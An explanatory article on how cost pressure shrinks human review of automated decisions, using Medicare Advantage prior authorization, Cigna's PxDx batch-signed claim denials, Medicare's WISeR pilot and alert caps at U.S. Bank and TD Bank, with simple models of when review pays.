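# How cost pressure removes human review from automated decisions

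## How human review fits into an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes entirely or almost entirely, by applying fixed rules or a statistical model to that person's records. Insurers use such software to decide which treatments they will pay for, welfare agencies to decide who qualifies for a benefit, and online platforms to decide which posts and accounts stay up. Many of these organisations also employ people to check the software's output. Human review means that a person examines a software decision or recommendation and has the power to change it. Reviewers are meant to catch the software's mistakes, but they are expensive. A salary pays for a limited amount of review time, while the software can handle another case at almost no cost. An organisation under pressure to save money therefore has a constant reason to pay for less review.

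Having a person involved in an automated decision guarantees little by itself. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes involvement that improves decisions from involvement that is a formality or a "symbolic gesture". Which kind an organisation has depends on where in the process the person is involved, what information they receive and how they can act on it.

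### One request, from intake to audit

American health insurance is a useful example because it has explicit rules about human review and published figures on outcomes. Medicare is the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the government pays to cover people entitled to Medicare, and they have about 35 million members in 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. Prior authorization is an insurer's approval that a patient or doctor must obtain before care is given. Claims review usually happens after care and settles whether and how much the insurer pays. Insurers commonly use software for both. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which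 37% of large insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims.

The steps from an incoming case, through software and people, to a decision and any appeal make up a decision pipeline:

intake → software score → routing → reviewer → decision → notice → appeal → audit

Suppose Ruth Adler, aged 74, breaks her hip, and her surgeon asks her Medicare Advantage plan to pay for three weeks in a rehabilitation hospital. Adler, the plan and its numbers are fictional, but the legal rules are real.

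At intake, the surgeon's office sends a form and sixty pages of records, and software extracts Adler's diagnosis, her age, how far she can walk and the length of stay. Some relevant information may already be lost at this step. A physiotherapist has noted that Adler lives alone up two flights of stairs, but the form has no field for that. Mello and colleagues report that health records often lack information about a patient's support outside the clinic, which makes predictions worse.

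A model then compares the extracted fields with the plan's coverage rules and past cases, and produces a score of 0.34, where 1 means a perfect fit with the approval criteria. The routing threshold is the score or rule that determines whether a case goes to a person. This plan automatically approves requests that score 0.80 or above and sends the rest to a physician, so Adler's request joins the queue. If the plan had set the threshold at 0.30, it would have approved her request immediately without human review, and she would have been no worse off.

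The reviewing physician sees the score, a recommendation to deny and a summary that the software wrote. Handle time is the time the physician spends on the case. An override is a change to the software's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. The physician is there because the law requires a health care professional to review any Medicare Advantage denial that rests on medical necessity, as the health policy organisation KFF explains in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The plan's software may approve Adler's stay without such a review.

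In 2025 the median response to a standard request took about a day, against a legal limit of fourteen, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Adler and her surgeon then receive a notice with the reason for the refusal, and what they can do next depends heavily on its wording. Bair argues in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2026) that each refusal should identify the coverage criterion, the exact element the patient failed to meet, the missing documents and the clinician who reviewed the case. Bair was writing about a government pilot in traditional Medicare, which is not run by private insurers, but a letter containing only "not medically necessary" would leave Adler in the same difficulty.

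If Adler appeals, the plan first reconsiders its own denial, and if it upholds the denial, the file goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that are reversed. KFF found that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. The 67% describes a small, self-selected group, since patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of denials in 2024. The overturn rate also differs from the override rate because it covers refusals Adler has already received, whereas an override happens inside the plan before she hears anything.

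Months later, an audit team pulls a sample of closed files. A thorough team also does below-threshold testing, which means checking a sample of the cases the software did not send to a person for errors no one caught. The audit comes too late to get Adler her hospital bed, but it may change the threshold for later patients.

### Three jobs a person can do

The physician in this example could be doing either of two jobs. The physician might read the file and make the decision, treating the software's score as one piece of evidence. Or the software might in effect make the decision, which the physician then approves or rejects case by case. The auditors do a third job, checking samples or exceptions after the decisions have taken effect.

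*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a way to sort forms of human review by cause and effect. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and they can step in to redirect it. If cases pile up when the person goes home, they are a gate; if decisions continue, they are a switch. A compulsory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes, whereas a two-hour veto window is a switch. Periodic review after the fact corrects future behaviour but cannot change the decision already made.

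Under this test, deciding with advice and approving decisions one by one are equivalent, because in both cases nothing takes effect until a person acts. A physician who reads sixty pages and one who only clicks "confirm" both satisfy a rule that requires just a human decision. The difference is whether the physician forms their own judgement, and that can change without anyone redesigning the process. On a busy day, a reviewer who used to start with the medical notes starts with the recommendation and looks in the notes for a reason to disagree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, also makes independent judgement less likely. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations.

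A gate also takes more staff time than sampling, because someone must review every case, so an organisation looking for savings will tend to move reviewers from gates to sampling. This is not always a mistake. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judge case-by-case approval to be the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and they expect it to decay into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Review of aggregate results can handle that volume but detects harm to individuals late. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of AI in software security, goes further, hypothesising that at high volume a sampled audit of limited, well-defined actions will catch more errors than approval of each one. The article says this would be refuted if approval kept its catch rate as volume rose.

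The usual advice is to combine several kinds of human review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system whose speech transcription makes more mistakes with some applicants than with others. The person watching in real time can set the AI evaluation aside and assess the applicant independently. But someone who sees applicants one at a time may well correct a few evaluations without noticing the pattern. People in two further layers, one overseeing the whole system and one overseeing compliance, can stop the evaluation module.

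### Four ways review shrinks

Reviewing capacity obeys simple arithmetic:

reviewers × minutes each = cases received × share sent to a person × handle time

Say Adler's plan receives 5,000 requests a week, sends 40% of them to a person and allows ten minutes for each. That makes 2,000 cases and 20,000 minutes, or ten reviewers with about 33 hours of reviewing time apiece. If the plan now cuts the team to five, it has 10,000 minutes. It can send 1,000 cases instead of 2,000, or allow five minutes instead of ten, or let a backlog grow until it hits the legal deadline. Review can shrink in four ways, and the equation contains all but the last:

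1. **Fewer reviewers.** The organisation cuts staff or leaves posts empty while the caseload stays the same or grows.
2. **Fewer cases sent to them.** The organisation moves the routing threshold, or sets an alert cap, which is a limit on how many suspicious cases the software may send to reviewers.
3. **Less time per case.** The queue stays the same length and the handle time falls.
4. **Less freedom to disagree.** Reviewers still have the files and the minutes, but an override costs them something: a written justification, a supervisor's signature, a worse performance score.

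Mello and colleagues report a worry that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs. The pressure can also be implicit. The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to be correct.

Eliminating reviewers altogether openly breaks any rule that requires a person, but the other three methods can formally comply with such a rule. The Medicare Advantage regulation, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, requires a reviewer with sufficient expertise and a current, unrestricted licence to review the case before the plan issues its decision. It applies only when the plan expects to refuse on grounds of medical necessity, so a plan can take other kinds of case out of the queue without breaking it. (KFF points out that state laws on AI in insurance likewise do not necessarily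 cover administrative refusals, such as a finding that the policy excludes a service.) The regulation also sets no minimum review time and does not address what happens to a physician who disagrees too often. A plan could therefore use all three methods at once and still put a licensed physician's name on every denial.

The physician's name no longer assures that the physician could have done anything useful. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Giving reviewers less time mostly limits their knowledge, while giving them less freedom limits their means to intervene and, before long, their motivation. In the paper's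 workshops, subject experts had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Reducing human review is sometimes harmless and can even help. Insurers approve most prior authorization requests, so Mello and colleagues consider the clearly allowable ones good candidates for automation, which would free reviewers for harder cases. If Adler's plan kept all ten reviewers and took 1,000 obvious approvals out of their queue, they would have twenty minutes for each remaining patient instead of ten.

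### Recognising a rubber stamp

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a person's part in a decision must be active and not a token gesture or "rubber stamp". Rubber-stamping is hard to measure as a general idea, but it can be tested for if it is defined as approving the software's output without examining the case. Reviewers who do not examine the case cannot base their approval on what is in the file, so they will approve wrong recommendations about as often as right ones.

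Organisations rarely run that test directly. What they usually have is logs, and these can show four signs, each with an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What the log shows | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case | Handle times too short for reading the file | The cases are trivial, such as duplicates, or the reviewer read the file outside the logged screen |
| Files never opened | An approval, and no record of the reviewer opening the medical notes | The one decisive fact appears on the first screen |
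| Override rate near zero | Reviewers change almost no recommendations | The software is nearly always right |
| Batch signatures | One click approves dozens of cases | The reviewer read each case first and signed them together |

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. Extremely short handle times can be close to conclusive. *Humanizing pulmonary care in the era of acoustic artificial intelligence* cites a court filing which alleges that clinicians at the insurer Cigna signed off more than 300,000 denials at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Unopened files are also strong evidence, although a reviewer who didn't open the file may still have read the software's summary of the patient. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries give reviewers an idea of the "right" answer in advance.

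The override rate is the figure managers quote most readily, and alone it proves the least. Take two offices that each handle 1,000 cases, and assume that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation. In one office the software is wrong 10 times and reviewers catch 9 of the errors. In the other it is wrong 200 times and reviewers also catch 9. Both offices report an override rate of 0.9%. One has let a single error through and the other 191. In general,

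override rate = (software error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct outputs × share of those wrongly changed)

and nobody can work back from the left-hand side to the share of errors caught without knowing how often the software is wrong.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares how often a reviewer overrides the machine with the machine's measured error rate. It treats a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors as someone who is not reviewing. That inference is sound only if the reviewer has handled enough cases. If the software errs once in 1,000 cases, a perfectly careful reviewer who handles 500 has about a 61% chance of seeing no errors.

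The error rate has to be measured independently of the reviewers whose work is in question. One way is to have someone else independently review a random sample of cases. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend including cases where the reviewer and the software agreed, because those are where a reviewer may have approved a wrong recommendation without checking it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests another way, which is to insert artificial anomalies regularly, wherever this harms nobody, and record how accurately and how fast people respond. Suppose Adler's plan slipped fifty wrong recommendations into the queue. An override rate near zero on ordinary cases would suggest that the software was accurate if the plan's physicians stopped forty-five of the fifty, but not if they stopped only two. Planted errors may be easier to spot than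 real ones, so a good result is less conclusive than a bad one.

A high override rate does not prove that oversight is good either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against equating frequent correction with good oversight and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. Reviewers may be changing correct decisions, or the software may be bad. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its makers have fixed it.

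## When a firm gains by paying for review

Checking a case saves a firm money only if the software is wrong, the reviewer notices, and the mistake would have cost the firm something. Let p be the chance that the software is wrong about a case, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and L the loss that the error would bring to the firm. Review then pays for the firm when

cost of reviewing one case < p × d × L

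In an invented example, an insurer's software wrongly approves 5% of bills, at an average of $500 each, and its reviewers catch 60% of those mistakes. A review then saves an average of $15 (0.05 × 0.6 × $500), which pays for six minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour. If better software cut the error rate to 0.1%, a review would save 30 cents, and the insurer would be right to stop paying for it.

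The rule is only approximate. All three quantities vary from case to case, which is a good reason to send reviewers only the cases that are doubtful or where an error would be expensive. The value of d depends on how much the firm spends, because giving reviewers less time per case makes review cheaper but lowers the chance of catching an error. A fuller version would also subtract the cost of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

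### Losses that fall on other people

L covers only the firm's own loss. The external cost, E, is the part of an error's harm that falls on someone else. Counting everybody's losses, review is worth having when

cost of reviewing one case < p × d × (L + E)

Say each $500 error also costs customers $3,500 in delays, lost work and worse health. With the same p and d, a review is now worth $120 to the firm and its customers combined. The firm will still pay no more than $15, so it skips a $60 review that would prevent twice its cost in harm. The same happens to every review that costs between $15 and $120, and that range widens as E grows.

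Whether an insurer gains from review depends largely on which kind of error the review catches. A wrong approval costs the insurer the whole bill, so it has a strong incentive to catch those. After a wrong denial, it keeps that money and loses only what appeals, complaints, regulators and departing customers cost it. If those costs come to less than the bill, L is negative, and the insurer would be financially better off not reviewing its denials, even if review were free. This is one argument for rules like Medicare Advantage's, which require a clinician to review denials but not approvals.

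Part of E may be a transfer. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 test that a patient has already had, the patient is $350 poorer and the insurer is $350 richer, so the two amounts cancel out in the total. The net harm is the patient's time and worry, any care they avoid in future, and the loss of protection they had paid for. A denial before treatment can be far worse, since the patient may never get the treatment.

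### Cigna's PxDx system

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum, a news organisation, examined internal documents that provide real numbers for the rule. The documents concern PxDx (from "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses on certain bills after patients have had a test or treatment.

Refusing a claim on medical grounds was traditionally slow. Staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it, and a medical director (a physician employed by the insurer) reviewed it. Former executives said this process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in around 2010 to find savings, said it was cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. The expense of review therefore protected patients with small bills from denials.

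Muney's team drew up a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. If the diagnosis on a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks the claim for denial. Medical directors then sign the denials in batches without opening the patient's file, according to former employees, one of whom said it took ten seconds to sign fifty. The more than 300,000 denials cited in the court filing were made over two months in 2022, and at 1.2 seconds each they took about 100 hours of physicians' time. Reviewing each file for ten minutes would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 145 physicians working full time for those two months.

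In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. The test takes about an hour and costs a few hundred dollars, and Cigna was then paying every claim for it without review. In a presentation, officials estimated that listing the test would mean refusing more than 17,800 claims a year and would save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per refusal.

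| What happens to one mismatched claim | Cost of handling it | Medical cost saved | Net gain to the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay without review | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Deny after full review | $200 (assumed) | $135 | −$65 |
| Deny by batch signature | $0.05 (assumed) | $135 | about $135 |

The $200 is a cautious reading of "a few hundred dollars", and the five cents is the cost of 1.2 seconds of a physician's time at an assumed $150 an hour. On these numbers, full review of 17,800 claims would have cost over $1 million more than it saved. With batch signatures, the estimated gain was about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test to the list.

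Checking the denials would have lost the payer money if few people appealed. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, described the logic: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Suppose that the 5% rate also held for the nerve test, that an appeal cost $300 to handle, and that everyone with a wrongly denied claim who appealed won. The last two are assumptions. For each wrong denial, the payer would on average keep $128 and spend $15 on appeals. L is then about −$113, so each error a reviewer caught would have cost the payer $113. The appeal rate would have to reach about 31% before a wrong denial cost the payer anything.

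This leaves out fines, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. Those costs were real but slow to arrive. Cigna had been using the system for more than a decade when the reporting prompted inquiries by Congress and state regulators.

A presentation by Cigna officials mentioned a "negative customer experience" and possibly higher out-of-pocket costs for patients, but neither reduced the projected saving. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified. Cigna eventually paid, but most people would not pursue $350 for that long.

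The value of p is unknown. A 1.2-second signature proves that nobody examined the file, but most PxDx denials may still have been correct under patients' policies. Muney said the list was meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with correct diagnosis codes. It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to answer further questions. It also said the reviews do not deny care because they come after the patient has had the service.

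After publication, Cigna made four objections, which ProPublica reported with its answers. Cigna said the article had described refusals of payment as denials of care and had reported that doctors had incentives to deny claims. ProPublica replied that it had said neither. Cigna also said the article gave the impression that the company had saved billions to boost its own profits, and that any savings went to its clients. ProPublica answered that the figure came from Muney and that Cigna had offered no evidence of how much it saved or passed on. Finally, Cigna said the article implied that all claims went through PxDx, though the article had explicitly said they did not.

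Cigna (2025) answered the Kisting-Leung lawsuit in May 2025, after a court had dismissed some but not all of the patients' legal claims. Cigna denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' insurance claims broke federal benefits law. It admitted using PxDx to facilitate payment for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" and to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

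The argument about speed is plausible for claims that match the list but weak for the nerve test, because Cigna was already paying claims for that test without review. The argument about clients is stronger. Many employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to run the plan, so a refused claim saves the employer money first. Some of that saving may reach employees as lower contributions. But the patient still has the bill, and an insurer competing for employers' business still has a reason to keep employers' costs down.

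### Measured speed and unmeasured care

A firm can also lose careful review it would rather keep. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which presents a standard model in the economics of incentives. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. For a reviewer, the measured task might be closing cases, and the unmeasured task might be reading them properly.

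Let t₁ be the effort that goes into closing cases, t₂ the effort that goes into careful reading, and b the reward for each unit of t₁. The reviewer chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

b × t₁ − C(t₁, t₂)

where C is the personal cost of the effort. Most people will do some careful work without extra pay, so t₂ starts above zero. The reviewer keeps adding to it until a little more would become a burden. Now the employer raises b. The reviewer closes more cases, which uses up time and energy, so careful reading becomes a burden sooner and t₂ falls. Nobody has told the reviewer to be careless.

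Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking. They conclude that weak incentives, or a plain salary, can be best when an important part of the job is hard to measure. Another remedy is to split the work, so that some people do the measurable tasks under strong incentives and others do the rest on salary.

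The reward doesn't have to be money. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and one director had denied 121,000 cases in two months. ProPublica did not report that pay depended on the scorecard. The model also doesn't fully explain PxDx, because it assumes that the employer wants the unmeasured work. If L is negative, the employer loses nothing when reviewers stop reading carefully and has no reason to redesign the job.

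The same bias can affect a budget. A finance department sees reviewers' salaries every month, but a wrong denial that nobody appeals appears in its accounts as a saving.

### Cheaper software and the price of checking it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to spread through the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time, experience and how long it takes to learn whether a decision was right. As the gap between the two costs widens, software can cheaply do more tasks that people cannot afford to check. The paper calls this set of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

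In that zone, they argue, it becomes rational for each firm to deploy unchecked systems, since the firm keeps the gains and passes much of the risk to others. This is the same external cost on a larger scale. They also expect the supply of competent reviewers to shrink, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people acquire judgement, and senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. They warn that an AI used to check another AI may miss the same errors, so that a clean check creates false confidence.

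The cost of automation, however, is not part of p × d × L, so cheaper software does not by itself make it less worthwhile to check a given case. It could do so indirectly by bringing in many small cases with a low L, as PxDx did with bills that Cigna had once paid without review. The software may also improve, which lowers p and justifies less review. The gap between the costs of automation and human review is dangerous only where errors remain common or severe enough to justify checks that firms don't pay for.

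The model's most important feature, that human limits keep the cost of verification high, is also an assumption, and the widening gap is derived from it. If a tool finds the two relevant pages in a sixty-page file, a reviewer can verify more cases in an hour. If an AI checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks, the two together may catch more errors than either would alone. How far such tools can lower the cost is an empirical question. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products were in areas where people can check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. This fits their theory, but those products were also among the easiest to build and sell. PxDx is also an awkward example for a theory about advanced AI, because a list of matching codes, more than a decade old, was enough to make proper review look unaffordable.

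### Who keeps the savings in Medicare's WISeR pilot

L also depends on how a contract divides the savings, and the formula for one US government pilot is public. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It introduces prior authorization for selected services in traditional Medicare in six states. A private vendor in each state reviews the requests. CMS encourages the vendors to use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial. Doctors can skip the request, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

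According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the vendor earns the following for each request it denies:

typical Medicare cost of the service × (1 − 2025 denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The second term removes savings that Medicare's existing contractors were already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%. (Press reports give a lower share than 25%: Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, has "up to 20%". CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.)

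For a service that costs Medicare $1,000 and had a 10% denial rate in 2025 (both figures are invented), a denial earns the vendor $225, or $202.50 with the worst possible quality score. The vendor could make up for that largest quality penalty by denying 11% more requests. If an appeal or a new request succeeds, the vendor loses its payment for that denial, but the formula adds no fine, so a wrong denial costs the vendor nothing beyond handling. If a clinician reverses a wrong denial before it goes out, the vendor gives up a possible $225.

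Some parts of the design counter the incentive to deny. CMS normally pays only for the first denial of a request, so a vendor gains nothing by refusing the same patient repeatedly. Doctors who win approval for at least 90% of their requests can become exempt, which removes cases that rarely need checking. CMS can also demand corrective action and withhold payment. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. They therefore have less reason to deny requests, but also less reason to find cheaper ways of reviewing them.

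The evidence on vendors' behavior is mixed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and found that Virtix, the Washington vendor, had denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. CMS also wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". The number of denials is unclear. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two vendors in those months, while Terzo, citing records from the same lawsuit, gives 5,944.

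In Texas, by contrast, the approval rate rose from about 62% on first submission to 84% after physician review, according to figures relayed in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If physicians were responsible for most of that rise, they were doing much more than signing, despite the incentive. But some of it may reflect requesting doctors sending in missing documents. In Ohio, the vendor Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Approval is the cheap default when only denials require a clinician, as it was for Cigna before PxDx.

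The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in autumn 2026. Researchers compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, so the new requirement is the likely cause. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the drop in the other services shrank from 21% to 18%.

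These figures measure how much care patients received, not how many requests were denied. Some doctors may have stopped asking, and when a doctor doesn't request a service, Medicare saves its full cost and the vendor earns nothing. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, also raises the possibility that doctors are adapting so fast that the extra work changes little about who gets care. In that case, the main lasting effect would be paperwork.

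Doctors and patients bear that burden, which the payment formula leaves out. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals also reported hiring staff to handle the requests. CMS argues that Medicare should not pay for care that isn't clinically appropriate, and if most of the lost injections were useless, the delays may be justified. Judging that requires knowing how often the vendors' denials are wrong. In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), lawmakers asked for some of the relevant figures: how often doctors appeal a denial, how often they win, and how many denied requests Medicare ends up paying for anyway.

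## How software settings limit the cases people see

A firm with a fixed review budget still has to choose which cases its reviewers see, and it usually does this with a number in the software's settings. This seemingly technical number determines which errors nobody will find.

### From a staffing budget to a cut-off score

A hypothetical bank uses software to look for money laundering. Each month, the software scores 10,000 customers by how unusual their transactions are. The bank has five investigators who can each examine 100 customers a month, so it caps alerts at 500. The investigators examine the 500 customers with the highest scores, and nobody looks at the rest. In this example, the investigators recognise every case they should report to the authorities.

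| Score | Customers | Share to report | Cases to report | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 200 | 50% | 100 | Yes |
| 80–89 | 300 | 30% | 90 | Yes |
| 70–79 | 500 | 20% | 100 | No |
| 60–69 | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | No |
| Below 60 | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | No |

The investigators find 190 of the 410 cases and miss 220. The cap has in effect created a routing threshold of 80 because the investigators ran out of time at that score, not because anyone chose it to match a level of risk.

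If the bank doubles its number of customers and keeps the same five investigators, the 500 alerts cover all 400 customers who score 90 or more, but only 100 of the 600 in the next band. The threshold rises to about 88, even though nobody has changed the settings. Investigators find about 230 of 820 cases, so the share they catch falls from 46% to 28%. But the share of alerts that lead to a report rises from 38% to 46%, and a manager who saw only that figure would think the monitoring had improved.

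If the bank had fixed the threshold at 80 instead of capping the alerts, the extra customers would have produced 1,000 alerts a month, and the bank would have had to hire more staff or let a backlog grow. With the cap, the bank had the same shortage of staff, but it didn't show up as a backlog.

Below-threshold testing can reveal missed cases. If investigators check 50 of the customers who scored 70 to 79, they will find about ten to report. The bank then knows that five more investigators would find about 100 more cases a month, and can decide whether that is worth the salaries. The result doesn't apply to lower scores. Investigators would have to examine 200 customers who scored below 60 to find one case.

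### U.S. Bank's alert caps

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest at the time, began using a monitoring program called SearchSpace in 2004. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in 2018, describes how the bank matched the number of alerts from the program to the size of its staff.

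One part of SearchSpace, called Security Blanket, scored how unusual transactions were for each customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. The bank then cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. In memos, the bank usually explained the cuts as a way to free investigators for "Queries", a set of 22 rules that were better at finding suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts. In June 2013 its wire-transfer report flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

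Another setting suppressed repeat alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), a Query could not flag an account that had produced an alert in the previous 90 days, even if that alert had led to a report of suspicious activity.

In 2012 the bank had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. It paid investigators below the market rate, and competitors hired them away. The bank had acknowledged in internal documents as early as 2005 that alert limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". In a December 2009 memo to the chief compliance officer, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme projected that suspicious activity reports that year would be 47% higher than in 2007 and law enforcement inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%.

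The memo also described below-threshold testing, in which investigators had checked 47 items just outside the alert limits. Of these, 17 had led to a report, which is 36%, although the memo gives 26%. The programme officer got no answer and sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

By November 2011 the test results looked worse. Over the previous year, between 30% and 80% of the sampled alerts had led to a report, depending on the Query. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to investigate the extra alerts, and in April 2012 it stopped the testing instead.

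According to the committee's minutes, a majority of the suspicious customers found by the tests would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind that claim used a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed it, and did not consider how long crossing took. The bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this reason out, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to read them.

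A new programme officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds, which it had chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The investigators' workload barely changed. The Query caps stayed until 2014. In 2013 the chief compliance officer deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the bank's chief executive.

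### What the caps missed and what they cost

After the OCC took action in 2015, the bank reviewed several past six-month periods, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million in transactions. The reports record suspicions and don't prove that crimes took place. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) attributes 1,528 of them, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. Some of the rest resulted from other failures, such as leaving out Western Union transfers by people who weren't customers.

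This review produced only about 9% as many reports as alerts, far below the 30% to 80% in the bank's own tests. Some gap is expected, because the tests sampled alerts just below the threshold and the review was much broader.

The bank's stated reason for cutting Security Blanket alerts also has some support. A consultant estimated that a limit of 1,000 alerts instead of 500 between April 2006 and December 2008 would have led to 561 more reports. That could have taken as many as 16,500 extra reviews, about 29 per report. Investigators' time may well have been better spent on Queries, but this cannot justify capping Queries when tests of them kept finding so much suspicious activity.

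The penalties came to $613 million, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* lists a $453 million forfeiture, $75 million to the OCC and $70 million to FinCEN. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but counted payments under the criminal settlement towards the other $115 million. The Federal Reserve (2018) added $15 million. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after two years if the company kept to the agreement.

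FinCEN separately fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him the capped system was inadequate, and staff had warned in memos that the team was "stretched dangerously thin".

Another 32 investigators, at an assumed $100,000 a year each, would have cost the bank $16 million over five years. The comparison with the $613 million in penalties is rough, because doubling the team might not have been enough and the penalties also covered other conduct, including a failure to report a customer's illegal lending business. Still, the penalties, imposed about eight years after the 2009 memo, probably exceeded what the bank had saved.

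### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

Executives at TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, discussed the U.S. Bank case as a warning. In 2018 one of them told an oversight committee that TD, unlike U.S. Bank, did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. By then TD had in effect stopped doing this analysis. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 monitoring rules, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2024.

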